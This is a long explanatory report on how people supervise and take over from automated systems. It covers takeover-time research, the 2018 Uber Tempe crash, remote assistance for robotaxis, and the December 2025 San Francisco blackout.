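Most of the 18 experiments used students. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the same predictions with licensed operating crews, who carried out realistic procedures with different degrees of automation in a full-scale nuclear power-plant simulator. The crews' situation awareness increased with more automation, the opposite of the lumberjack prediction. The expected effects on workload and on performance during failures didn't appear.

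Wickens and colleagues responded with five objections, the most important being that the automation hadn't failed. Crews had tested the plant's pressure-relief system manually and with a computerised procedure system at three degrees of automation. The failure was a plant valve that didn't close, and the procedure system kept working. Wickens and colleagues argue that the lumberjack effect is about failures of the automation, such as a procedure system that suggests a wrong step.

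If a river drone loses a motor and its software promptly alerts the commander, more automation should make the emergency easier to handle. But if the vision model fails to recognise a swimmer, the automation itself has failed, and a commander who relies on it may never know. The power-plant result is encouraging for cases like the lost motor, but a fire service can learn little from it about missed swimmers.

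Another objection is to the measure of situation awareness, for which the crews rated how important various plant readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open, and Wickens and colleagues think knowing the plant's current state is what helps in a failure. They also point out that the crews' own ratings of out-of-the-loop problems did follow the lumberjack pattern. These ratings are less objective than the performance data, but they matter when the question is whether people feel they have lost track.

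Their remaining objections are statistical. Each condition had eight crews, which may have been too few to reveal a difference in performance during failures. Without a measure of routine performance, nobody could compare the gains in normal operation with the losses during failures.

Jamieson and Skraaning kept their sceptical conclusion in their reply, *The Harder They Fall* (2020). They also have a more general reason to doubt laboratory results. In an earlier exchange, they adopted the sociologist Charles Perrow's view that complex technological systems differ from simple ones in kind, not just in their number of parts. If so, researchers can't use an experiment with moving boxes to predict what happens in a control room, however many students take part. Jamieson and Skraaning would rather study complex work directly and derive design principles from what they find.

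The two sets of results differ in at least who took part, what failed and how the researchers measured awareness. Nobody can tell from these studies alone which difference explains the disagreement. Wickens and colleagues' objection about the valve accounts for much of the disagreement, since automation that works can help people with a fault elsewhere and still leave them unprepared for its own faults. But the objection doesn't show that the lumberjack effect occurs in real control rooms, which they accept is an open question. A better test would give licensed crews a procedure system that occasionally skips a step, and then ask them which valves are open.

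### Losing skill over months

Lost awareness and lost skill can both make an operator slow or clumsy when taking over control, but they need different remedies. An operator who has lost track of a process may recover after a quarter of an hour with the displays, but more time with them won't help one who no longer remembers how to stabilise it.

Laboratory studies of takeover mostly measure lost awareness, because participants learn the task shortly before the experiment. To measure skill loss, researchers would have to test experienced people without the machine, let them work with it for months, and then test them without it again. They would also need a comparison group that kept working by hand, since a new work schedule or harder cases could lower performance too.

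Bainbridge's case for skill loss relies on general findings about memory and on the difference between experienced and inexperienced process operators. It makes the loss plausible but doesn't estimate how fast it happens. The rate probably varies with the skill. She expected the finer points of manual control, such as timing and how strongly to react, to deteriorate most. A drone commander might therefore lose within a season the ability to hold a drone steady by hand in a gusting wind, but still remember for years how to read a river.

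New operators present a harder problem. A firefighter who starts supervising drones after years of searching rivers knows where people get trapped. A recruit whose first search is with the drones may never learn this, so the service could lose the skill even if no one forgets it. Testing today's commanders would not reveal this loss, because they learned the work before the drones arrived.

### What helps

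To keep operators in practice, Bainbridge suggests that they control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or use a simulator if that isn't possible. A simple simulator is enough to teach how a process behaves, but operators need a realistic one to develop fast and accurate reactions. She also warns against training only fixed responses. Training can't simulate unforeseen faults, so operators need practice in using what they know to solve unfamiliar problems.

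Operators can need a lot of practice. In the arithmetic above, the operator of the most reliable machine would need about 100 simulated failures over 200 working days to get as much practice as a colleague whose machine fails once in 100 tasks. Operators probably don't need that many to stay competent, but one training day a year is unlikely to be enough. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. She rejects the cheap alternative of staging failures in the real system because operators would stop trusting the machine.

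A second approach is to leave the operator part of the decision. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) describes an experiment in which twelve professional pilots tracked a target course, monitored for changes and attacked targets. The computer helped only with the attacks. Under full automation, it found the target, identified it and released the weapon. Under partial automation, the pilot still decided whether to release. The pilots responded faster to the monitoring task under partial automation, although full automation left them with less to do. The release decision may have kept them engaged, but the experiment had so few pilots that it would be risky to assume the same for other work.

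Computer assistance can also make performance worse. Bainbridge reports a study by Ephrath in which this happened because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer's as well. Ephrath and Young found that people controlled a single process better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. This suggests giving operators help when workload is high and withdrawing it when workload is low, which would also give them some practice. The operator must then know at every moment which tasks the computer is handling, or each may leave a task to the other.

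Transparent displays are meant to help operators follow a machine's decisions by showing what it is doing and why. The evidence for them is encouraging but not simple. The results of the RoboLeader experiment supported showing people the reason for a recommendation but not the age of the information. Bainbridge suggests a more demanding kind of transparency, in which the computer makes decisions by methods and at a speed that the operator can follow, even if this is less efficient. A search drone, for example, might search the outer bank first because firefighters would, although this makes the flight slightly longer.

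Operators may also learn less from a good display. Bainbridge cites research in which people remembered information better when they had to think about its meaning. If a display makes everything clear at a glance, operators may respond quickly for years without learning how the process works. They would also struggle if the display failed in an emergency, so she endorses a suggestion to wire the most important readings directly to their instruments. A trial of such a display should therefore include a session in which it goes blank.

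## How does control pass between a person and a machine during a mission?

An operator who has been watching a machine for hours may lose track of what it is doing and then need time to take over safely. Designers therefore have to decide who can start a handover and what the machine does if nobody responds.

### Who starts the change

With *adjustable* autonomy, which many researchers call adaptable automation, the operator changes the division of work during the mission. With *adaptive* autonomy, the machine changes it in response to the operator or the situation. With *mixed-initiative* autonomy, either can start a change.

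Suppose a river search commander is about to make a long radio call to the boat crew. In an adjustable system, the commander first permits the drones to track possible victims on their own. In an adaptive system, the software detects that the commander has not answered two alerts and lets the drones start tracking. In a mixed-initiative system, the software might offer to take over the tracking, and the commander could accept or refuse.

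*Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation*, a US Army review (Vogl, D'Alessandro et al., 2024), contrasts adjustable and adaptive systems with static automation, in which the division of work stays fixed. A pilot can switch a static autopilot on or off, but it doesn't respond to how busy the pilot is. The review also notes that changing the settings of an adjustable system is an extra task for a pilot who may already be overloaded. An adaptive system removes that task, but it has to detect correctly when the pilot needs help.

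In Oberacker and colleagues' MOSAIC system, one operator supervised five robots and could raise or lower the autonomy of one robot or the whole team at any time. Driving a robot by hand overrides its other instructions, and operators typically do this to recover a robot or make a delicate movement.

### Triggers and their errors

An adaptive machine needs a trigger, a condition that makes it change the division of work. Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012) distinguish the trigger from the change that follows. This is useful because a machine can take over the wrong task even when it steps in at the right moment.

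Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, list five kinds of trigger. Each can go wrong in its own way, as these examples for a drone crew show:

| Trigger | Example | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Critical event | A radio relay fails | Designers didn't foresee the event, or the commander is coping well without help |
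| Operator's performance | Three alerts go unanswered | Help comes only after performance has dropped |
| Physiological signals | The commander's heart rate rises | The commander has just run along the bank |
| Model of the operator | The model predicts overload with four drones in the air | The prediction doesn't fit this commander |
| Combination | Unanswered alerts and a raised heart rate | One signal fails to appear, so no help comes |

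Physiological signals could reveal a problem before performance drops, but they are hard to interpret. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) review 100 articles on handovers in cars. They warn that movement and surroundings add noise to readings from wearable sensors, and note that researchers use heart rate and its variability to measure both drowsiness and workload. A drowsy operator may need more to do and an overloaded one less, so a machine that confused the two could make matters worse.

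A trigger with a single threshold can also make control flip back and forth. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) gives the example of a light that is green when a value is above 50% and red otherwise. If the value hovers around 50%, the light keeps changing. Engineers can prevent this with hysteresis, the use of different thresholds for switching on and off. For instance, the drones might take over tracking when the commander's estimated workload rises above 80% and hand it back only when it falls below 60%.

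*Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025), a meta-analysis of 35 studies, found the largest benefits with triggers based on the operator's state, followed by event triggers. Performance triggers had the smallest and least consistent benefits. Operators may experience a performance trigger as a rebuke because the machine steps in just after they make a mistake. In experiments by Sauer and colleagues, such triggers sometimes increased people's perceived workload, fatigue and anxiety. However, the studies in the meta-analysis also differed in their tasks and equipment, so the triggers may not account for all of the difference in benefits.

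### Adaptive and fixed allocation compared

Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser also tested adaptive automation in an experiment with 16 young adults. Each completed twelve simulated five-minute reconnaissance missions with one drone and one ground robot. They identified targets, helped the robot past obstacles, answered radio messages and watched a map for symbols that moved. This last task tested how well they kept track of the wider situation.

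In the manual missions, participants had no help. In the static missions, a program took over target identification halfway through. In the adaptive missions, the program took over at the same point, but only if the participant had noticed fewer than half of the first four map changes. After the halfway point, participants noticed 22.6% of changes in the manual missions, 42.9% in the static ones and 57.8% in the adaptive ones.

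Parasuraman and colleagues' own figures make it hard to accept their conclusion that adaptive automation works better than static automation. The program came on in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions, at the same point as in the static missions, so nearly everyone had the same help at the same time in both conditions. The results also held when the researchers left out the participants who hadn't received help. Better timing therefore can't explain much of the 15-point difference. The experiment is better evidence that automating one task helps people notice changes elsewhere.

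Four map changes are also too few to identify who needs help. If each change is an independent test, a participant who usually notices 40% of changes has about a 52% chance of noticing at least two of the four and getting no help. A participant who usually notices 60% has about an 18% chance of noticing fewer than two and getting help they may not need.

In Johnson's meta-analysis, adaptive automation improved task performance by about 0.35 standard deviations, which would put the average person using it ahead of roughly 64% of people without it. It also improved safety-related measures, such as situation awareness and recovery from failures, by about 0.30 standard deviations and reduced workload by about 0.50.

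These averages don't show that adaptive allocation beats fixed allocation, because the comparison groups included people with no automation as well as people with static automation. Some of the benefit may come from having any automation. Only about half of the studies found that people performed their main task better. None measured whether people kept their skills over the long term.

Johnson also reports experiments comparing adaptive systems with adjustable ones. Under high stress, people who controlled the changes themselves used more active strategies and felt more confident. In a low-stress setting, Sauer and colleagues found no clear advantage for any kind of automation in the main task. A fire service could therefore reasonably start with an adjustable system and add automatic changes only where trials show that commanders are too busy to make them.

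### Calling a play

Adjusting each function separately takes time that a busy operator may not have. Miller and Parasuraman, in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, propose a solution based on a sports team's playbook. The operator calls a named plan, or "play", and the machines work out the details. The operator and the machines must share a model of how each large task divides into smaller ones.

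In *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, Miller (2005) illustrates the idea with a play called "Overfly target", in which an aircraft flies close enough to a target to record images of it. The smaller tasks include taking off, flying to the target and photographing it, and the flight to the target is further divided into a series of waypoints. An operator in a hurry can call the whole play and let the software choose the aircraft and the route, while one who knows about a danger on the way can set each waypoint.

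Miller also proposes seven degrees of authority for the machine. They resemble Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels, but include one in which the machine only comments on the operator's plan. Different parts of the same play can have different degrees. For example, a river commander who calls "search the east bank" could give the drones full authority over their route but require approval before they start tracking. The commander could also limit the play's resources, for instance to three drones.

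This was a proposal to extend the playbooks of the time, in which the machine's authority hardly varied. The software made a plan and submitted it for approval before or while carrying it out. *Designing by Degree* describes more recent support for varying authority. Experts assessed three ways of delegating work to an uncrewed naval vessel and judged that mixing levels of authority across the stages of a decision best fitted operational, regulatory and technical realities. Their opinion of the design is not evidence that crews perform better with it.

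*A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance in Human Supervision* (2005) describes three experiments with a simple playbook. Participants supervised up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag against an equal number of opponents. They used plays, set waypoints by hand, or combined the two. As the title states, the flexible interface improved performance. A game has known rules, but a real mission may need a plan that isn't in the playbook. The operator then has to give detailed instructions, possibly at the busiest moment.

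Miller warns that overriding a play can also cause trouble, because the operator may act too late or destabilise a system in the middle of a manoeuvre. For example, ordering a drone to stop halfway through a tight turn between trees may be more dangerous than letting it finish.

### One handover, step by step

Researchers have studied handovers most closely in cars. Suppose a car is driving itself at 120 km/h while the driver watches a film, and a broken-down lorry blocks the lane ahead. The system is at level 3 on SAE International's scale, so the driver may look away but must take over on request.

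In the first step, *detection*, the car has to recognise that it is approaching a situation it can't handle. The distance at which it does so sets the time budget, which is the time left before the car reaches that situation. At 120 km/h, a car covers 33 metres a second, so a seven-second budget requires detection about 233 metres ahead.

The car then gives an *alert*. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) found in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* that drivers responded about 1.4 seconds sooner to a sound or a vibration than to a visual signal alone. The averages behind this comparison each came from no more than five studies, but the difference makes sense because a driver watching a film may not see a light on the dashboard.

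The driver starts rebuilding awareness after looking up, and has to find the hazard, check the mirrors and work out what the surrounding traffic is doing. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment by Gold and colleagues in which drivers had low situation awareness when given seven seconds to take over, a time budget that researchers commonly use. The driver relies on this awareness to decide whether to brake or change lanes.

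To act, the driver must choose what to do and have hands and feet in position. Putting down a phone and reaching for the wheel can take longer than perceiving and understanding the alert. But having hands on the wheel doesn't prove that the driver is ready. Liang and colleagues cite findings that how long drivers take to get into position hardly varies with the situation, possibly because the movement is largely a reflex.

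The last step is *confirmation* that the driver now has control. Vogl and colleagues recommend signalling clearly when and why control is passing, with ample warning before automation hands over a task. Without confirmation, a driver who has nudged the wheel may believe the car is still braking for the lorry.

Experiments usually measure only part of this sequence, the takeover time. It runs from the alert, or from the critical event if there is no alert, to the driver's first deliberate input. Many researchers define that input as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%. Takeover time doesn't measure how early the car detected the problem or whether the driver's response was good.

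### How long drivers take

Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. They collected 520 takeover times, each a mean or median for one experimental condition. These times averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. To separate the causes of this variation, the researchers fitted a statistical model. Its baseline was an urgent situation with an audible alert, in which the driver was doing a visual task without holding a device and had no other traffic to consider.

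| Situation | Estimated mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.15 seconds |
| Alert also vibrates | 1.80 seconds |
| Driver has no visual task | 1.95 seconds |
| Driver must consider other traffic | 2.58 seconds |
| Alert has no sound | 2.66 seconds |
| Driver is holding a device | 2.71 seconds |
| Situation is not urgent | 3.43 seconds |

Drivers also improved with practice, responding about a second faster the second time they had to take over in an experiment. Many studies test each person repeatedly, so their averages may be too optimistic for a driver who gets a first request after months of uneventful trips. Zhang and colleagues found no clear effect of age, possibly because older drivers compensate by taking over promptly even when they don't have to.

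Nearly all of these studies used simulators, where a crash has no consequences. For comparison, Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds for 1,143 takeovers that four vehicle manufacturers reported. This is less than half the average in the meta-analysis. But the drivers and situations may also have differed, so the comparison doesn't show how much simulators distort the results.

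### Why the mean is a poor target

A developer could easily shorten drivers' average response time by alerting them later, but this would make the handover more dangerous. In studies that compared a short time budget with a long one, drivers took an average of 1.35 seconds more to respond with the long one. Drivers who have time use it to check the mirrors and adjust their position.

The mean also hides the slow responses that cause crashes. Suppose drivers have seven seconds to take over, and two designs each produce 1,000 takeovers. With the first design, 980 drivers take 2 seconds and 20 take 12 seconds, for a mean of 2.2 seconds. With the second, every driver takes 4 seconds. The first design has a much lower mean, but 20 of its drivers respond too late, while none do with the second.

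Real takeover times also have a slow tail, though a less extreme one. Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with longer mean times also had more variation, so the mean gives some information about slow drivers. But it gives little information about very rare cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep. Researchers also excluded drivers who never responded from the means, which makes the results look better than they were.

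A fast response can still be unsafe. In some studies, drivers who had little time to take over braked or steered dangerously hard. Developers would learn more by measuring the proportion of drivers who have the car safely under control by the time they need to. They would need very large samples to estimate how often rare failures occur, and a typical study has only about 20 people.

Liang and colleagues propose adapting the time budget to the driver. The car would predict how long the driver needs to take over, then add a buffer to complete the manoeuvre and allow for prediction errors. Using studies that recommended a particular budget, they calculated an average buffer of 6.00 seconds on top of an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. They expect results to improve as the budget grows and then decline slowly, because drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm, but they have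 not yet measured this pattern.

An adaptive budget would work best for limits that the car can identify well in advance, such as the end of a stretch of motorway. It can't give the driver more time when the car detects an obstacle late. If a slow driver needs nine seconds to take over and the car detects a lorry five seconds away, the handover will fail even if the car predicts the driver's response time accurately.

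### Who has control?

Mode confusion occurs when an operator is mistaken about which mode a machine is in. Suppose the river commander steers a drone around a tree by hand and then lets go of the controls. The commander assumes the drone has resumed its search, but the software is still in manual mode. The drone hovers and leaves that stretch of river unsearched, although all the equipment is working.

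Adaptive systems add to this risk because they change modes without an order from the operator. According to some studies in Johnson's review, people may fail to take over because they expect the machine to handle the situation. In one study, frequent or unexplained changes made people wonder whether the automation was faulty. Johnson recommends displaying the current mode and, preferably, the reason for it.

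Even when everyone knows which mode the system is in, it can be unclear who has authority. If the commander orders a drone home while the software directs it to keep tracking a victim, the concept of operations has to state which order prevails. Larwood and colleagues explain such conflicts by describing the person and the machine as running separate cycles of observing, interpreting, deciding and acting, possibly at very different speeds. The machine may therefore act before the person has finished interpreting the situation.

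Larwood and colleagues suggest looking for these problems during design. Engineers draw the two cycles side by side, mark every exchange of information, list how each exchange could fail, and trace the causes and effects. Their example is an imaginary program that recommends a landing order to an air traffic controller. If its recommendations change too often or take too long to understand, the controller may start to ignore them or follow them blindly. The example shows how to use the method, but not whether it finds more faults than other kinds of hazard analysis. One of those other kinds also found unclear handovers in a flight test.

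As a precaution, the machine can keep control until the person accepts it. Recording when the person accepts would also help after a crash, because Liang and colleagues expect legal disputes to depend heavily on vehicle data recorders. But a car approaching a lorry can't wait indefinitely for the person to accept.

### Reaching safety without help

The alternative is a machine that reaches a safe state by itself, as SAE International's scale requires from level 4 upwards. Such a car might slow down, leave the lane and stop on the hard shoulder. A car that still needs its driver can also slow down while it waits, which gives the driver more time. At 60 km/h, it would take 14 seconds to cover the 233 metres to the lorry, instead of seven.

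A safe fallback gives the operator more time to respond. A driver with seven seconds to respond has to be in the seat, awake and reasonably practised. Once the car has stopped safely, a remote operator could take several minutes to study the camera images and choose a way past the lorry. The operator still has to resolve the problem, and if the vehicles in a fleet stop too readily, a long queue of them could end up waiting for help.

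A fallback also depends on the machine detecting that it needs one. If the car doesn't recognise the lorry, it won't alert the driver or begin to stop. A driver watching the road might notice the lorry in time, but one watching a film probably won't. Reliable detection therefore matters more when the driver no longer has to supervise.

The safe state depends on the machine, and some machines can't simply stop. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a humanoid robot must keep balancing even when it loses its network connection, so it needs to do the balance calculations on board. Two humanoids carrying a heavy part together are harder to stop safely. A communication delay can put them out of step, and the resulting forces can threaten the balance of both, so they need a way to put the part down without the network.

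## How did the human role change as driverless cars went from trials to service?

A car that can stop safely by itself doesn't need a driver ready to take over within seconds. Companies that run driverless taxis, or robotaxis, have therefore removed the drivers, but they still employ people to give the cars guidance, collect them and sometimes steer them remotely. *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026) cites an International Energy Agency count of about 8,000 commercial robotaxis in roughly 20 cities. The number more than doubled during 2025.

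People have worked with these cars in six main roles:

| Role | Where the person is | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Two-person test crew | Driver's seat and front passenger seat | One watches the road, ready to take over; the other records unusual events |
| Single safety driver | Driver's seat | Watches the road, takes over and may also record events |
| Monitor in another seat | Usually the front passenger seat | Watches and can have the car stop, but has no steering wheel |
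| Remote assistant | An operations centre | Answers requests from cars with information or a suggested path |
| Remote driver | An operations centre | Steers, brakes and accelerates |
| Roadside crew | Travels to the car | Drives it away, repairs it or has it towed |

Companies don't all use these roles in this order, and several roles can exist at once. Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with a monitor in the front passenger seat. Motional removed the safety drivers from its Las Vegas robotaxis only in December 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Self-driving & robotaxis* page, which summarizes Bloomberg's reporting.

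### From two operators to one

The best-documented change of role was at Uber, which was testing its own driving software in modified Volvos in Tempe, Arizona. Until autumn 2017, each car carried two people. One sat in the driver's seat and watched the road. The other, called an event tagger, sat beside the driver and used a laptop to follow the car's planned path and label unusual events for the engineers.

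In September and October 2017, Uber gave both jobs to the person in the driver's seat. It later told investigators that a new tablet had made the labelling simple enough for that person to do, and that the change allowed it to run more test cars.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, examined this decision in its final report on the crash that followed, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). It concluded that the tablet had made labelling easier but had left the remaining operator with more to do. That operator occasionally had to look away from the road to use the tablet. The car had also lost a second person who might notice a hazard and whose presence reminded the driver to pay attention. A designer who only listed the tagger's tasks could easily miss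 the effect of the tagger's presence on the driver.

Uber's operators were supposed to sit with their hands hovering over the steering wheel and a foot over the brake. They could drive for up to ten hours, with a break after at most four and a half. Each car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, usually only after someone reported a problem. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine.

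### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of these cars was driving itself at about 45 mph when a woman pushed a bicycle across the road in front of it, away from any crosswalk. The car hit and killed her. The NTSB reconstructed the last few seconds from the car's data and the camera facing the operator:

| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | The operator looks down towards her phone |
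| 5.6 seconds | The software detects the pedestrian but doesn't recognise her as one |
| 3.9 seconds | The car comes out of a curve, and an attentive driver would now have her in view |
| 1.2 seconds | The software determines that a collision is imminent but holds off braking |
| About 1 second | The operator looks up |
| 0.02 seconds | The operator starts to steer away |

The software classified the pedestrian alternately as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else. Each time it changed the classification, it treated her as a new object and ignored where she had been, so it couldn't predict her path. It also couldn't represent a pedestrian who intended to cross outside a crosswalk, although Uber's operators met such pedestrians regularly and learned about them in training.

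Uber had programmed the car to wait one second before braking hard in an emergency, so that false alarms could clear and the operator could take over. But the software detected the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact, and at that speed the car needed 2.1 seconds to stop under full braking. To stop in time, the operator would have had to recognise the danger before the software did. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and respond.

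Volvo's emergency braking system might also have prevented the crash, but Uber had set it to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber did this because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.

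The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone for the whole trip. She spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, once for 26.5 seconds. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the car and the road as the probable cause. It said Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and a lack of measures against automation complacency (over-reliance on a machine).

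Marc Green, a human-factors specialist, objects to that ranking in *Death By Uber 4*. He argues that the operator was bound to lose vigilance after 72 routine runs of the same route, and that talk of complacency blames the operator's state of mind. Streaming a show, unlike drifting attention, is deliberate, so the NTSB had reason to hold her responsible. But the NTSB also found that people are consistently very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and Uber had already caught 18 other operators with their phones. Green's view is more useful to a company trying to prevent another crash, because a new operator would have had the same job.

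Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with two people in each car. The driver now only watched the road and took over when necessary, for at most four hours per shift. The other person did the labelling and also watched the road. If the driver looked away for several seconds, a new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also cut the maximum test speed to 25 mph, kept Volvo's braking system on and rewrote its software to allow for jaywalkers. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Because Uber changed the crew, the supervision and the car together, it is impossible to tell from its later record how much the second person helped.

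### Owners who supervise their own cars

People who buy a car with driver assistance can have much the same job as Uber's operator. At level 2 on SAE International's scale, the owner has to supervise the car constantly, without three weeks of training, a colleague in the next seat or a supervisor.

The NTSB found that driver inattention and overreliance on automation contributed to two Tesla crashes of this kind, one in Williston, Florida, in May 2016 and one in Culver City, California, in January 2018. In the Culver City crash, the car ran into a stationary fire engine. The findings are consistent with the provisional explanation Sparrow and colleagues gave for such collisions.

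After the Williston crash, the NTSB recommended that six manufacturers develop better ways to sense whether a driver is paying attention and to alert one who isn't. Carmakers have few alternatives to such monitoring, since they can't give every customer a second operator or a four-hour shift. Uber could also expect its safety drivers' job to end once the software was good enough, whereas an owner has to supervise for as long as the car has only driver assistance.

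### Advice from a distance

A robotaxi without a safety driver has to handle emergencies by itself, but it can ask a person for help with an ambiguous situation. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how this help works. Their replies, collected in *Company responses to RAO letter* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026), are the most detailed public account of the work done by the people who provide it.

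At Waymo, the largest of these services, a car that meets an unusual obstruction sends a request for help. Software assigns the request to an available agent qualified for that kind of request. The agent looks at the scene, then answers a question or suggests a path, while the car keeps driving or waits. The car then checks the suggestion and decides whether to follow it. The exchange usually takes seconds, and the agent then rejoins a pool that takes requests from any car. According to Waymo, the cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent has answered.

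Waymo's agents avoid much of the problem that Uber's operator faced, since they don't have to watch one uneventful drive for hours. But they start each request without having seen what led up to it. They have a few seconds to catch up, whereas the process operators Bainbridge described came in early to do so.

The companies differ in the powers they give their remote staff. The delays in the table are the time a signal takes to travel between the car and the remote centre. They don't include the time a person needs to understand the scene.

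| Company | What remote staff can do | Signal delay |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | Median of 150 milliseconds from US centres, 250 from the Philippines |
| Tesla | Advise, change the car's path and, as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 mph | Not disclosed |
| Zoox | Monitor the fleet, assess scenes and suggest paths | 333 milliseconds at worst |
| May Mobility | Suggest manoeuvres or approve those the car proposes | 100 to 140 milliseconds, 500 at worst |
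| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 milliseconds |
| Motional | Review path plans | 300 milliseconds from the car, 80 back to it |
| Aurora (lorries) | Give information or advice | Not disclosed |

In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the senator's staff analysed the replies and treated the spread in delays as a safety risk. They cite research on remote driving, which a delay of 300 milliseconds can make dangerous. Such a delay matters less when an agent advises a stationary car, because the agent needs far longer than that to understand the picture. It is a greater concern for Tesla's remote drivers, because a car travelling at 10 mph moves 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds. Tesla didn't disclose its delay.

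Tesla says its staff rarely drive cars remotely, do so only as a last resort, and can take over only when the car has stopped or is barely moving. Remote driving may become more important for the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals for a roadside crew to use. Elon Musk told shareholders in December 2026 that Cybercabs get stuck and staff drive them remotely, according to AIAIAI.FYI, citing CNBC. Waymo has a more limited tool that can prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph. Waymo had used the tool only in training when it replied to the senator.

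Only Waymo gave a staffing figure that can be compared with its fleet size. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. This ratio isn't a fan-out figure, because no agent supervises a fixed group of cars and some of the cars are parked. Whether 70 agents are enough depends on how often the cars request help. At 30 seconds per request, for example, one request from each car about every 21 minutes would keep every agent constantly busy.

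All seven companies refused to say how often their cars request help. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and argued that the raw count is a poor measure of performance because so many requests resolve themselves. May Mobility argued that the companies' numbers aren't comparable. Both objections have some merit, but the companies could address them by agreeing on a definition, such as requests per thousand miles in which a person's answer changed what the car did.

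The inquiry covered companies operating in the United States, so it has no figures for Chinese fleets. Waymo mentions in its reply that some of its American and Chinese competitors use remote driving, but gives no details.

Every company assured Senator Edward J. Markey that its cars would reject dangerous advice from remote agents. His office contrasts this with an NTSB investigation, which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote agent gave it incorrect information. A car can reject a path blocked by a cyclist because it can detect the cyclist, but it is less able to catch a wrong answer when it requested help because its own assessment was uncertain. The senator's staff also wondered whether the agent lacked a US licence or saw outdated images, but they had no evidence of either.

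### When many cars ask at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent requests for a human agent to confirm that this was safe. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It acknowledges that a spike in requests created a backlog, which delayed some answers and added to the congestion.

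The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) includes the city's account, in which Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to have cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. According to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, at least three cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires.

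A confirmation rule that causes almost no delay in a small fleet can block streets in a large one. Suppose 70 agents each need 30 seconds per request, so together they answer 140 a minute. If 700 cars send requests at the same moment, the last one waits five minutes. Some cars will send another request at the next dark signal, and others will get stuck behind the cars that are waiting.

The cars also blocked one another. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance treats each car separately. An agent who answers the next request in the queue may be helping a car that other cars are still blocking. Somebody would have to look at the whole street and decide which cars to move first, which is closer to a traffic controller's work.

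Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software didn't appear to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Missy Cummings, who had studied waiting times in drone control with Mitchell, said the event showed that remote assistance needs to be regulated. The two views are compatible. Waymo could reduce the number of requests by changing the software, and it has since updated its cars to handle blackouts better, but a different kind of event could still cause a surge.

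Zoox told the senator that, as a more general precaution, it monitors how busy its remote staff are and can add people, move requests to another centre or take robotaxis out of service. Withdrawing cars works best before a surge in requests, since a car that is already stuck still needs help.

The blackout also drew attention to the police officers and firefighters who move disabled cars, though no company hired them to do it. City officials and Waymo agreed at a public hearing that they relied too much on these responders, SFCTA reports. A firefighter who has to move a robotaxi is doing a roadside crew's work at a time when the fire service has few people to spare.

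### Legal roles

California adopted new rules for these cars in April 2026. California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of the rules for testing, defines three roles by what the person does:

- An *autonomous vehicle test driver* sits in the driver's seat, supervises the car and can take over immediately.
- A *remote assistant* gives the car information, advice or a new goal, but doesn't drive it.
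- A *remote driver* performs all or part of the driving in real time from somewhere else.

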